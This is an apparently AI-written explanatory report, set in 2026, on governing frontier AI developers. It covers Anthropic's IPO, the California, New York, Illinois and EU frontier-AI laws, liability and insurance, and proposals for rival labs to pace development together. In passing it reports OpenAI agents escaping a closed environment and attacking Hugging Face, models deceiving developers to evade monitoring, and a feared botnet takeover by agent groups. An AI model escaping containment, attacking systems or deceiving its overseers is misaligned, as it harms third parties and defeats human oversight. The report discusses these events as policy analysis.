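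Anthropic's trust would face the same problem, probably in a worse form. Even if it found a fourth vote on the board to remove Amodei, it would have to run Anthropic without him, and perhaps without his sister and the other founders.

### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

The law scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, think OpenAI and Anthropic are wrong to raise billions from investors who want profits and then let "self-appointed" guardians decide how much profit to sacrifice. They argue that guardians with this much power can hurt investors and damage their own mission too.

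Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission, even against Unilever's wishes. In 2021 those directors announced they would not renew the license of the brand's Israeli distributor. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever shares. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the distributor permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

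Fried told Gioino that much the same thing happened at OpenAI. The directors thought Altman couldn't be trusted to run a safe company, but he ended up staying, while they and several leading safety researchers left.

He is right about what happened, but two cases are a small sample, and his account of OpenAI stops too early. The nonprofit that lost the fight in 2023 still legally controlled the business in 2025. That control gave two attorneys general grounds to intervene, and they secured a safety veto and a duty to put the mission first. If OpenAI had been an ordinary corporation, Altman could have restructured it without asking them.

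Fried prefers Anthropic's design because investors could remove its guardians, which he thinks would keep the guardians from going too far. He said this in June, before the prospectus revealed how many votes the founders would have. The investors' power also offers little reassurance to anyone who worries that the guardians will not go far enough. He acknowledges that the trust is untested, and it is not known to have overruled Anthropic's managers.

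### Musk's lawsuit

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding purpose in court, but lost on 18 May 2026 because the jury found that he had sued too late. The case shows that private lawsuits are an unreliable way to protect a company's mission. Most people could never bring one, and Musk owned a competitor and had obvious reasons to want OpenAI to fail. The attorneys general are better placed, since they represent the public and can see more of the company. But they are elected politicians with limited staff and many other cases, so OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on who holds those two offices.

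### What changes when a company lists its shares

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Anthropic's new shareholders have almost no say in how it is run. The company warns in its prospectus, quoted by Lichtenberg, that they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote". It also says there that directors must balance shareholders' returns against the mission, so an investor who later objects to a costly safety delay will have a weak case.

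In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. The shares jumped on their first day of trading, so any discount was too small to spoil the sale.

The prospectus also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Hardly any company has ever given investors such a warning about its product, but it is not strong evidence of candor, because lawyers list every risk they can think of in a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits over hidden ones. Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly, and that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, as a company selling shares has an incentive to do.

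Shareholders without votes can still pressure a company by refusing to give it more money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic must earn or raise the difference, and a falling share price would make raising it more expensive. Employees who hold shares can also now see each day how a delay affects their savings.

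However, a listed company has to publish regular financial reports and answer questions from analysts. Gadinis thinks this could make Anthropic keep its commitments as effectively as anything in its special structure. He may be right about spending and lawsuits, but financial reports are much less likely to reveal that a model behaved strangely in testing.

The early evidence is mildly encouraging. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models less than two weeks after it went public, when it was riskiest to disappoint its new shareholders. But the founders are still in charge and the company has just raised a large amount of money, so a pause after two bad years would be a better test.

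### Why OpenAI is waiting

In September Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he called it an "ill-advised moment" because OpenAI had too much safety work to do and had to work out how the industry and governments could cooperate. Berkowitz reported that he thought OpenAI could do this work better as a private company. Later that month Altman said OpenAI would wait to go public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

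His reason makes sense, since a private company can delay a model without an immediate drop in its share price. But OpenAI still faces pressure from investors while it is private. As Basu noted, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and people who buy at that price will want to sell their shares one day.

They may also want OpenAI to be easier to sell. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure prevented it from getting a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. The attorneys general, who had refused to let OpenAI drop its nonprofit's control, would then have to decide whether to refuse again with a trillion-dollar listing pending.

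## Legal duties and liability

Two state attorneys general have authority over OpenAI because it started as a nonprofit, but no official has similar authority over Google or Meta. A law can bind all AI developers at once. It also eases competitive pressure, because a company is less likely to fall behind by taking precautions if its rivals must take them too.

California, New York and Illinois now have laws for frontier developers, and the European Union's AI Act includes rules for the most capable models. The American laws mostly require the safety frameworks that companies were already publishing.

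### Turning a promise into a duty

California's SB 53 came first and took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework and to "implement" and "comply with" it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must explain how the company sets its capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside testers, how it protects model weights, and how it handles the risks of models that only its own staff use.

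As of 2026, California's attorney general can sue an AI company for breaking its own safety policy, which previously risked only some bad press. This would apply, for example, to a company that promised to test whether every new model can help people develop biological weapons, then skipped the test to meet a launch date.

Under this law, the company still decides most of what it promises. It can also change those promises if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could drop a promise to pause without breaking the law. The law may even discourage ambitious promises, because a company that makes fewer commitments has fewer it could violate.

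SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. It makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. It will probably be hard to decide which statements are misleading. For example, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled its pace of progress, which was true but more reassuring than the company's private estimate. A court would probably not find that this statement broke the law.

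### Four laws compared

According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's RAISE Act originally went further than California's law, but the amended version follows it closely. Illinois's SB 315 also borrows from California and adds a yearly audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The EU took a different route. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, notes that the AI Act gives developers of the most capable models only four extra duties, all broadly worded: evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A code of practice fills in the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but the four duties aren't. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have all signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the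 EU AI Office Actually Have?*

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, and of smaller models that the EU's AI Office picks out |
| What they must publish | A framework, and a report with each new model | Same as California | Same as California, with the framework due from 2028 | A framework, which they may shorten or redact |
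| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit from 2028 | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
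| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

The operations in the first row are the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. Using outside estimates from May 2026, CSIS found only three models above the American threshold, all from xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen more above the European one. The real numbers are probably higher, because developers seldom disclose how much computing power they used. This also makes it hard for outsiders to tell which developers the American laws cover.

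A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as methods improve. If a company can build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the model falls outside the American definition. The EU's AI Office can add such a model to its list on its own, while in California a state department can only recommend a new definition to the legislature.

Illinois's audit requirement goes beyond anything in the other two states. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review of its risk report, but a developer in Illinois won't be able to withhold an unfavorable audit report. The developer will still choose and pay the auditor, however.

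Under the EU code, outside evaluators examine the model more than the company. Developers can skip this evaluation if the model is similar to one already considered safe, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. Developers could use the second exception often because the field has so few experts.

### Would OpenAI have had to report the Hugging Face attack?

California's SB 53 probably did not require anyone to report the attack on Hugging Face. The law requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which it defines in four ways. Two of them require a death or an injury. Another requires harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt in the attack, and the economic damage was minimal.

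The remaining kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents got out of a closed environment, but lawyers could argue for a long time about whether they deceived anyone. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers had narrowed some kinds of incident to those "that actually result in harm". This was a mistake, because an escape that hurts nobody lets regulators learn of a danger before it causes harm.

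Illinois uses the same four definitions, so its shorter deadline wouldn't have helped. The EU's code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that fits the attack much better, but the AI Office could not yet enforce anything in July. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

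The public might not have learned much from a California report anyway. The state keeps incident reports out of its public records and will publish only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027. Secrecy protects companies with weaknesses that attackers could still exploit. But it would also have kept Anthropic from learning what OpenAI disclosed, which prompted Anthropic to search its own test records.

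Employees may fill some of the gap. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a firing, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired the person anyway. The law doesn't name outside evaluators such as METR among the people staff can safely report to. New York dropped its own whistleblower section.

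### Fines that take minutes to earn

The $3 million fine for a repeat offence in New York or Illinois equals about 34 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its mid-2026 rate of $47 billion a year. Illinois can also fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day, which Anthropic took in every second at that rate. Even for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest with full duties, a $1 million fine is only 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

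A $1 million fine would not deter a developer that could save $500 million a year by secretly halving its safety work, even if the developer were certain to get caught. A court might add together fines for several violations, and a public lawsuit could cost the developer far more in lost customers and staff, but then most of the deterrence comes from the publicity.

Earlier versions of these laws were stricter. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set fines of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent after that, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and then $300 million. New York's original act set fines ten times as high as the present ones, required audits, and banned the release of any model that posed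 an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Amendments lowered the fines and removed the audit requirement and the ban.

The European fine is much larger. Three percent of $47 billion is $1.4 billion, or about 11 days of Anthropic's revenue. The AI Office can also demand documents, inspect models and order a company to fix problems (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can restrict a model's sale in the EU, and a company can be fined just for refusing to answer its questions, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

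The AI Office is small for the job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These are reasonable first steps, but a large fine deters a company only if it believes the office has time to build a case.

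New York's attorney general also announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### When a broken promise is deception

A company can get into legal trouble over a voluntary promise even where no AI law applies. American consumer protection law bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. Broadly, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision.

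No law required Snapchat to make messages disappear, but it told users that they would, even though recipients could save them in several ways. The FTC charged the company with deception, and Snapchat settled in 2014. An AI developer that advertised outside testing of every model and then quietly skipped it could face the same charge.

This law works best against secret breaches. Anthropic announced that it was withdrawing its promise to pause, so a customer who signed up afterwards could hardly claim to have been misled. A company can also protect itself by promising very little. Anthropic's description of its safety goals as "not hard commitments" is honest, but it also makes it harder for a prosecutor to show that the company broke a promise.

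When a company breaks a safety promise, the FTC has to show that the promise mattered to customers. That is easy for a promise about reliability but much harder for one about preventing a pandemic, even though breaking the pandemic promise might matter far more to everyone else.

The penalties are uneven as well. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and fines the company for any violation. Snapchat paid nothing in 2014 but accepted 20 years of privacy monitoring. Facebook, which had been under a privacy order since 2012, paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

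In October 2026 the FTC demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The demand is not an accusation, and neither company has been found to have deceived anyone. The agency can compare what a company told the public with what its staff wrote to each other, which METR can do only when a company allows it. OpenAI's executives reportedly answered warnings about poor monitoring by pointing to the launch schedule. Such documents could show whether that conflicts with anything OpenAI told its customers.

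### Liability, and a company too small to pay

A developer that is liable for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator specifies how. The new state laws preserve this older form of liability. Only the attorney general can sue under the RAISE Act, according to the New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026), but the act does not limit anyone's existing rights, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) shows. A company can still bring an ordinary lawsuit if an AI agent damages its systems.

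Liability works well for damage that a developer can afford to pay for. If a faulty agent has a 10 percent chance of doing $50 million of damage, the developer expects to pay $5 million and should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the fault.

It works badly for catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected loss to the world is

0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion

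A developer worth $1 trillion can't pay more than $1 trillion, after which it is bankrupt. So its own expected loss is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

and it has reason to spend only that much on prevention.

The developer faces an expected loss of $10 billion only if it believes the 1 percent estimate. An optimistic chief executive who puts the chance at one in 10,000 will see an expected loss of only $100 million. Liability therefore has the weakest effect on the people most likely to underestimate the danger. It also could not be enforced after human extinction.

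### Three proposed repairs

Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. In a negligence case, victims must prove that the company was careless, which is hard when the evidence is on its servers and nobody agrees on what counts as careful AI development. If victims could prove carelessness only half the time, a developer with an expected loss of $10 billion under strict liability would have an expected loss of $5 billion under negligence.

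Strict liability can't raise the figure, because the company still has only $1 trillion. Critics also object that it would make developers pay for harms they couldn't have prevented, such as a crime by a customer who got around good safeguards. That could push companies to refuse useful requests from doctors and security researchers. One compromise is to apply strict liability when a model escapes or attacks someone, and ordinary negligence when a person misuses it, because the developer has much more control in the first case.

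Compulsory insurance would give insurers a financial reason to check how safely a developer operates. An insurer that might have to pay a large claim would want to see test results, and could charge a careless company more. The developer would also have to pay a premium every year, whereas its managers may ignore a small chance of ruin.

Insurance against a $10 trillion catastrophe with a 1 percent chance of happening each year would cost at least $100 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's mid-2026 revenue. Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. A law could instead require $100 billion of cover, which would cost about $1 billion a year at the same odds. That would pay for outside scrutiny but leave most of the loss uninsured. Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes to work from, so their prices would be partly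 guesswork.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed awarding punitive damages after near misses. Punitive damages are payments on top of the victim's loss, normally to punish especially bad conduct. Weil would use them to charge companies for the catastrophes they risked while they can still pay, since an actual catastrophe could bankrupt them.

The sums are startling. In the example, the developer ignores $90 billion of the expected harm. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a smaller accident that reveals the same flaw. To make the developer take account of the missing $90 billion, a court would have to award

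$90 billion ÷ 0.10 = $900 billion

If the accident did $100 million of damage, the calculation would require punitive damages of $900 billion, or 9,000 times the victim's loss. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the loss, which would be $900 million here. Lawmakers might be able to change the rules, but a jury would still have to estimate the cost of a disaster that never happened.

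Huge damages would also give companies a reason not to look for near misses. Anthropic might have hesitated to search its old test runs for break-ins if each discovery could have cost it billions. Any such rule would need to greatly reduce damages for companies that report what they find, and heavily penalize those that hide it.

Together, these reforms would make developers more careful about accidents their companies could survive. They would still leave developers with too little incentive to prevent the largest accidents, which is the best argument for checking dangerous models before anything goes wrong.

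### The federal government asks politely

The US government has so far made such checks voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their hacking abilities. The order rules out using this program to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

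An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Trump put off signing that draft after objections from the industry and from his former AI adviser David Sacks, according to PPC Land. Ninety days would have hurt a company in a close race, but a government lab may need more than 30 days to understand a new model.

Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations expects American developers to take part, if only to head off stricter rules. Craig McDonogh, who runs an AI ethics consultancy, objects that only careful companies will join, and careless ones will face no consequences for staying away. Both could be right, since the main American developers had already agreed to let a government center test their models. The order is weakest against a future developer with no reputation to protect.

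According to CSIS, ten days after the order the government used export controls to block people who aren't US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models. So it was willing to restrict a model for national security reasons while declining to require a safety test.

The White House has also opposed the state laws. A December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them. A single national rule would be simpler for companies and could cover every state. But if Congress overrides the state laws without a comparable replacement, developers could be left with no binding American duty to publish a framework and follow it.

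By contrast, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost $91 million, about 0.2 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at the mid-2026 rate. Unlike a single $1 million fine, the penalty would keep growing until the company fixed the problem.

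### What Anthropic wants from Congress

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that publishing safety policies was no longer enough. Anthropic had backed the laws in California, New York and Illinois because nobody yet knew what the dangers would be, and poorly targeted rules could have created paperwork while missing the real risks. He now thought the risks were clear enough to regulate AI models more like airplanes.

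Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test any model above a certain level of computing power. They would assess the risks of hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. The government could block a release if the results were bad enough. The testers could work for a public agency or for private firms that the government licenses and inspects.

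The power to block releases would fix the main weakness of evaluators like METR, which can criticize a release but not stop it. But officials could abuse that power to punish a company. A judge had to step in when the government retaliated against Anthropic over its limits on military use, and the power to block releases would make such retaliation easier. Amodei asks for safeguards against political favoritism and would confine the power to the four dangers. Courts would have to enforce those limits, which might delay the release of a finished model.

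By November Amodei had five principles for a federal law. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, let outsiders test and audit them, and give evaluators a permanent place inside the company. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and slow capability gains across the whole field so that safety work can keep up. State laws already require risk assessments, and Illinois will require audits. None of the four laws compared above requires embedded evaluators or limits how fast AI may improve. Setting such a limit by law would also avoid some of the competition law problems that rivals could face if they agreed on one privately.

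### Are big companies writing rules to keep out small ones?

Economists have long suspected that established companies welcome regulation because it hurts their smaller rivals more. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which an industry uses the rules meant to restrain it for its own benefit. Karpf raises a similar suspicion when he complains that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and OpenAI faced one too after it called in 2023 for powerful models to be licensed.

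The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Suppose complying with a law costs $20 million a year, whatever a company's size. That is 0.04 percent of Anthropic's revenue but half the revenue of a startup that brings in $40 million.

The state laws largely avoid this problem by imposing their heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, of which $20 million would be less than 4 percent. Few smaller companies could afford to train a frontier model, and those that do mostly have to publish a short report about it and report serious incidents.

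The charge is stronger against rules based only on computing power. Amodei's testing requirement would apply to models above a threshold, and his outline has no exemption for companies with little revenue, so it could cover a well-funded newcomer with an enormous model and hardly any customers. Exempting the newcomer would be a bad idea, because its model could be as dangerous as Google's, but the government could pay for its tests. Developers that publish their weights have a stronger objection, because a rule that lets officials "reverse" a release works only if the company can take its model back.

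The record also suggests that big developers are not using heavy regulation to hold back smaller rivals. CSIS describes how audit requirements were dropped from the California and New York bills amid industry opposition, and the federal review was shortened from 90 days to 30 after similar complaints. Companies trying to burden small rivals with paperwork would have wanted to keep those rules.

Weak rules can serve large companies too. A developer that follows a mild law can tell customers it is regulated, and can ask Congress to replace stricter state laws with a similar federal one. OpenAI says it contributed to the EU's code and endorsed it, and wants rules that are "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based". Most people would agree with those aims, so they reveal little about which rules a company wants. Its positions on audits, the size of fines and government power to block its models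 are much better evidence.

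## Agreements among rivals to slow down

Congress could take years to pass a law limiting how fast AI advances, but an agreement among the companies to slow down could come much sooner. The industry uses "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up.

### Why a company might slow with others but not alone

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by itself. In June, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), it said it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. These positions are consistent. In the earlier example of two developers, a careful developer could expect 60 if its rival was careful too, but only 32.8 if its rival cut safety. A company facing those payoffs should want an agreement,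 but it should also want to cheat, since cutting safety while its rival stayed careful was worth 68.

Public appeals don't change these payoffs. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but Felstead points out that no company paused. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

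In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both of their companies endorsed the letter within hours. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field, which the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do, according to the letter (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, which is a more modest request than asking for a slowdown.

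### A limit, a way to check it, and a response to cheating

An agreement needs a limit that everyone can measure. The companies could cap the computing power they use for training, which is fairly hard to hide because it takes so many chips and so much electricity. But a developer can also improve its models through better methods. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused Anthropic's recent acceleration, so a cap that kept that growth steady would not have prevented it.

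The companies could instead wait a fixed time before using a new model to help build the next one. The wait is easy to measure, but someone has to decide which models are powerful enough to require it and check that no researcher is using them early. A limit on capability itself would be closest to what people worry about, though a developer might be tempted to test its models badly so that they appear to stay under it.

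The agreement also needs a way to catch cheating quickly. Suppose two developers agree to slow down for two years. Each values a month of slowing together at 10 and a month of racing at 6, because racing makes a disaster more likely. A developer that secretly speeds up gets 16 a month until its rival finds out, after which both race for the rest of the two years. If that takes *d* months, the cheater gains 6 in each of those months and loses 4 in each month that remains. Cheating pays if

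6d > 4(24 − d)

which means that it has to go unnoticed for more than 9.6 months. An inspector who would notice within nine months is enough to keep both developers honest.

If the developers expect the race to end in six months, a cheater needs to go unnoticed for only 2.4 months to benefit. So inspectors have to work faster as the companies get closer to the most dangerous systems, when each company has more to hide.

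Embedded evaluators could do the inspecting, but an agreement also needs a consequence for cheating. In the example, both developers go back to racing, which punishes the honest developer and the public along with the cheater. Fines would target the cheater more precisely, if someone had the power to impose them. Felstead quotes Anthropic as saying that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

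### Nine hours in September

OpenAI was moving towards pacing before Amodei published his essay. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On 11 September, news broke that he had discussed a voluntary pause with his staff, coordinated with rivals if they agreed (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026).

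Amodei's essay appeared the next morning. He wanted to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build better AI, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could go wrong. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His plan has three steps, which Amodei says the world need not take strictly in order:

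1. Every frontier company lets embedded evaluators in.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step only. This was the one it could take alone, but it doesn't by itself slow anything down.

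Musk endorsed the essay an hour after it came out, Altman early that afternoon and Hassabis in the evening. Musk had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in 2023, but Berkowitz notes that he had not joined previous industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Altman went furthest, promising that OpenAI too would let in embedded evaluators and saying it didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition law before acting on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Musk and Hassabis agreed with the direction but made no specific promises. Four days later, TechRadar complained in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* that nobody had said which model would be delayed as a result.

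Altman took OpenAI employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had considered, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. The newsletter said OpenAI would probably struggle to get every developer to accept one.

### What Anthropic did alone

By the end of November, Amodei had announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it acts on human intentions and values. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

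The company listed several measures besides pausing the general release of new frontier models. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders of the teams that build its models (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that safety researchers can still use the model then, and that Amodei calls these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

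Moving more than 100 people off capability work is a sacrifice for a company that is short of experts, but the delay slows progress less than it might seem to. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. At that rate, if Anthropic did no capability work for six weeks, it would still make 92 weeks of progress at the old pace in the other 46 weeks of the year. It would have to stop for 26 weeks to make only one year's progress at the old pace. The actual delay affects only one stage of capability work.

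The 14-day wait is weaker still. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control of its AI. Six 14-day waits would postpone that loss by 84 days, and only if the company made no progress while it waited.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. If there are six generations, as Häggström assumes, the waits would add up to 12 to 18 months, about the extra time Amodei hoped for in September. So he is asking Congress for roughly the delay he thinks the world needs, and is voluntarily doing about a fifth of it.

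Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). We can't tell why from one day's trading, but the rise weakens the excuse that shareholders would never tolerate a delay.

### What the other companies had done by December

OpenAI's clearest slowdown came before September. Axios reported that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. It may have added excellent safeguards in between,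 but few people would call that pace slow.

OpenAI later delayed GPT-6.1, and on 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced a delay of its own, OpenAI published a proposal for limits on superintelligence that would apply to everyone.

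On the public evidence, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta deserve less credit. All three signed the White House accord, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models the day before Amodei announced his delay. Amodei wanted to slow that process, and Hassabis had said Amodei's essay pointed in the right direction.

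### When is it illegal to slow down together?

Competition law gives the companies a reason to be vague about what they have agreed. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the good they do for competition against the harm. But some kinds are illegal per se, which means that courts won't consider any justification for them. If three bakeries agree to bake fewer loaves to raise the price of bread, they can't defend the agreement by arguing that people eat too much bread.

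Sharing safety findings is the easy case, and the Frontier Model Forum exists partly to do it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, Amazon and Meta joined the next year, and in 2025 the members agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. If Google tells Meta how someone tricked a model into explaining a nerve agent, customers lose nothing. In 2014, American regulators took a similar view of rivals sharing information about cyberattacks. The members still must not discuss prices or launch plans.

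Even safety talks between engineers can turn into collusion. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. They and Daimler had used technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust to agree not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required. Regulators who remember this case will be nervous when AI companies meet to discuss how careful to be.

| What rivals agree to do | Position under American law |
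|---|---|
| Share findings about dangerous flaws | Lawful, if they leave out prices, launch dates and business plans |
| Ask Congress together for a limit | Lawful |
| Use the same safety tests | Usually lawful, if each company decides for itself what to do about the results |
| Hire the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Doubtful |
| Delay releases or limit training together | Very doubtful, and possibly illegal per se |

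Felstead illustrates the doubtful cases with a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If one model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Because one company's failed test keeps another company's product off the market, a court could see the scheme as a limit on output. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend than a direct agreement, but they could have the same effect.

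A pause is more likely to work if companies make a firm commitment, accept inspections and face penalties for cheating, but these terms are also strong evidence that the companies made an illegal agreement. A vague understanding carries less legal risk but does almost nothing to improve safety.

The companies could argue that they slowed down to protect the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978, when a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that cheap engineering would be dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the harm from AI could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside the market. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government doesn't.

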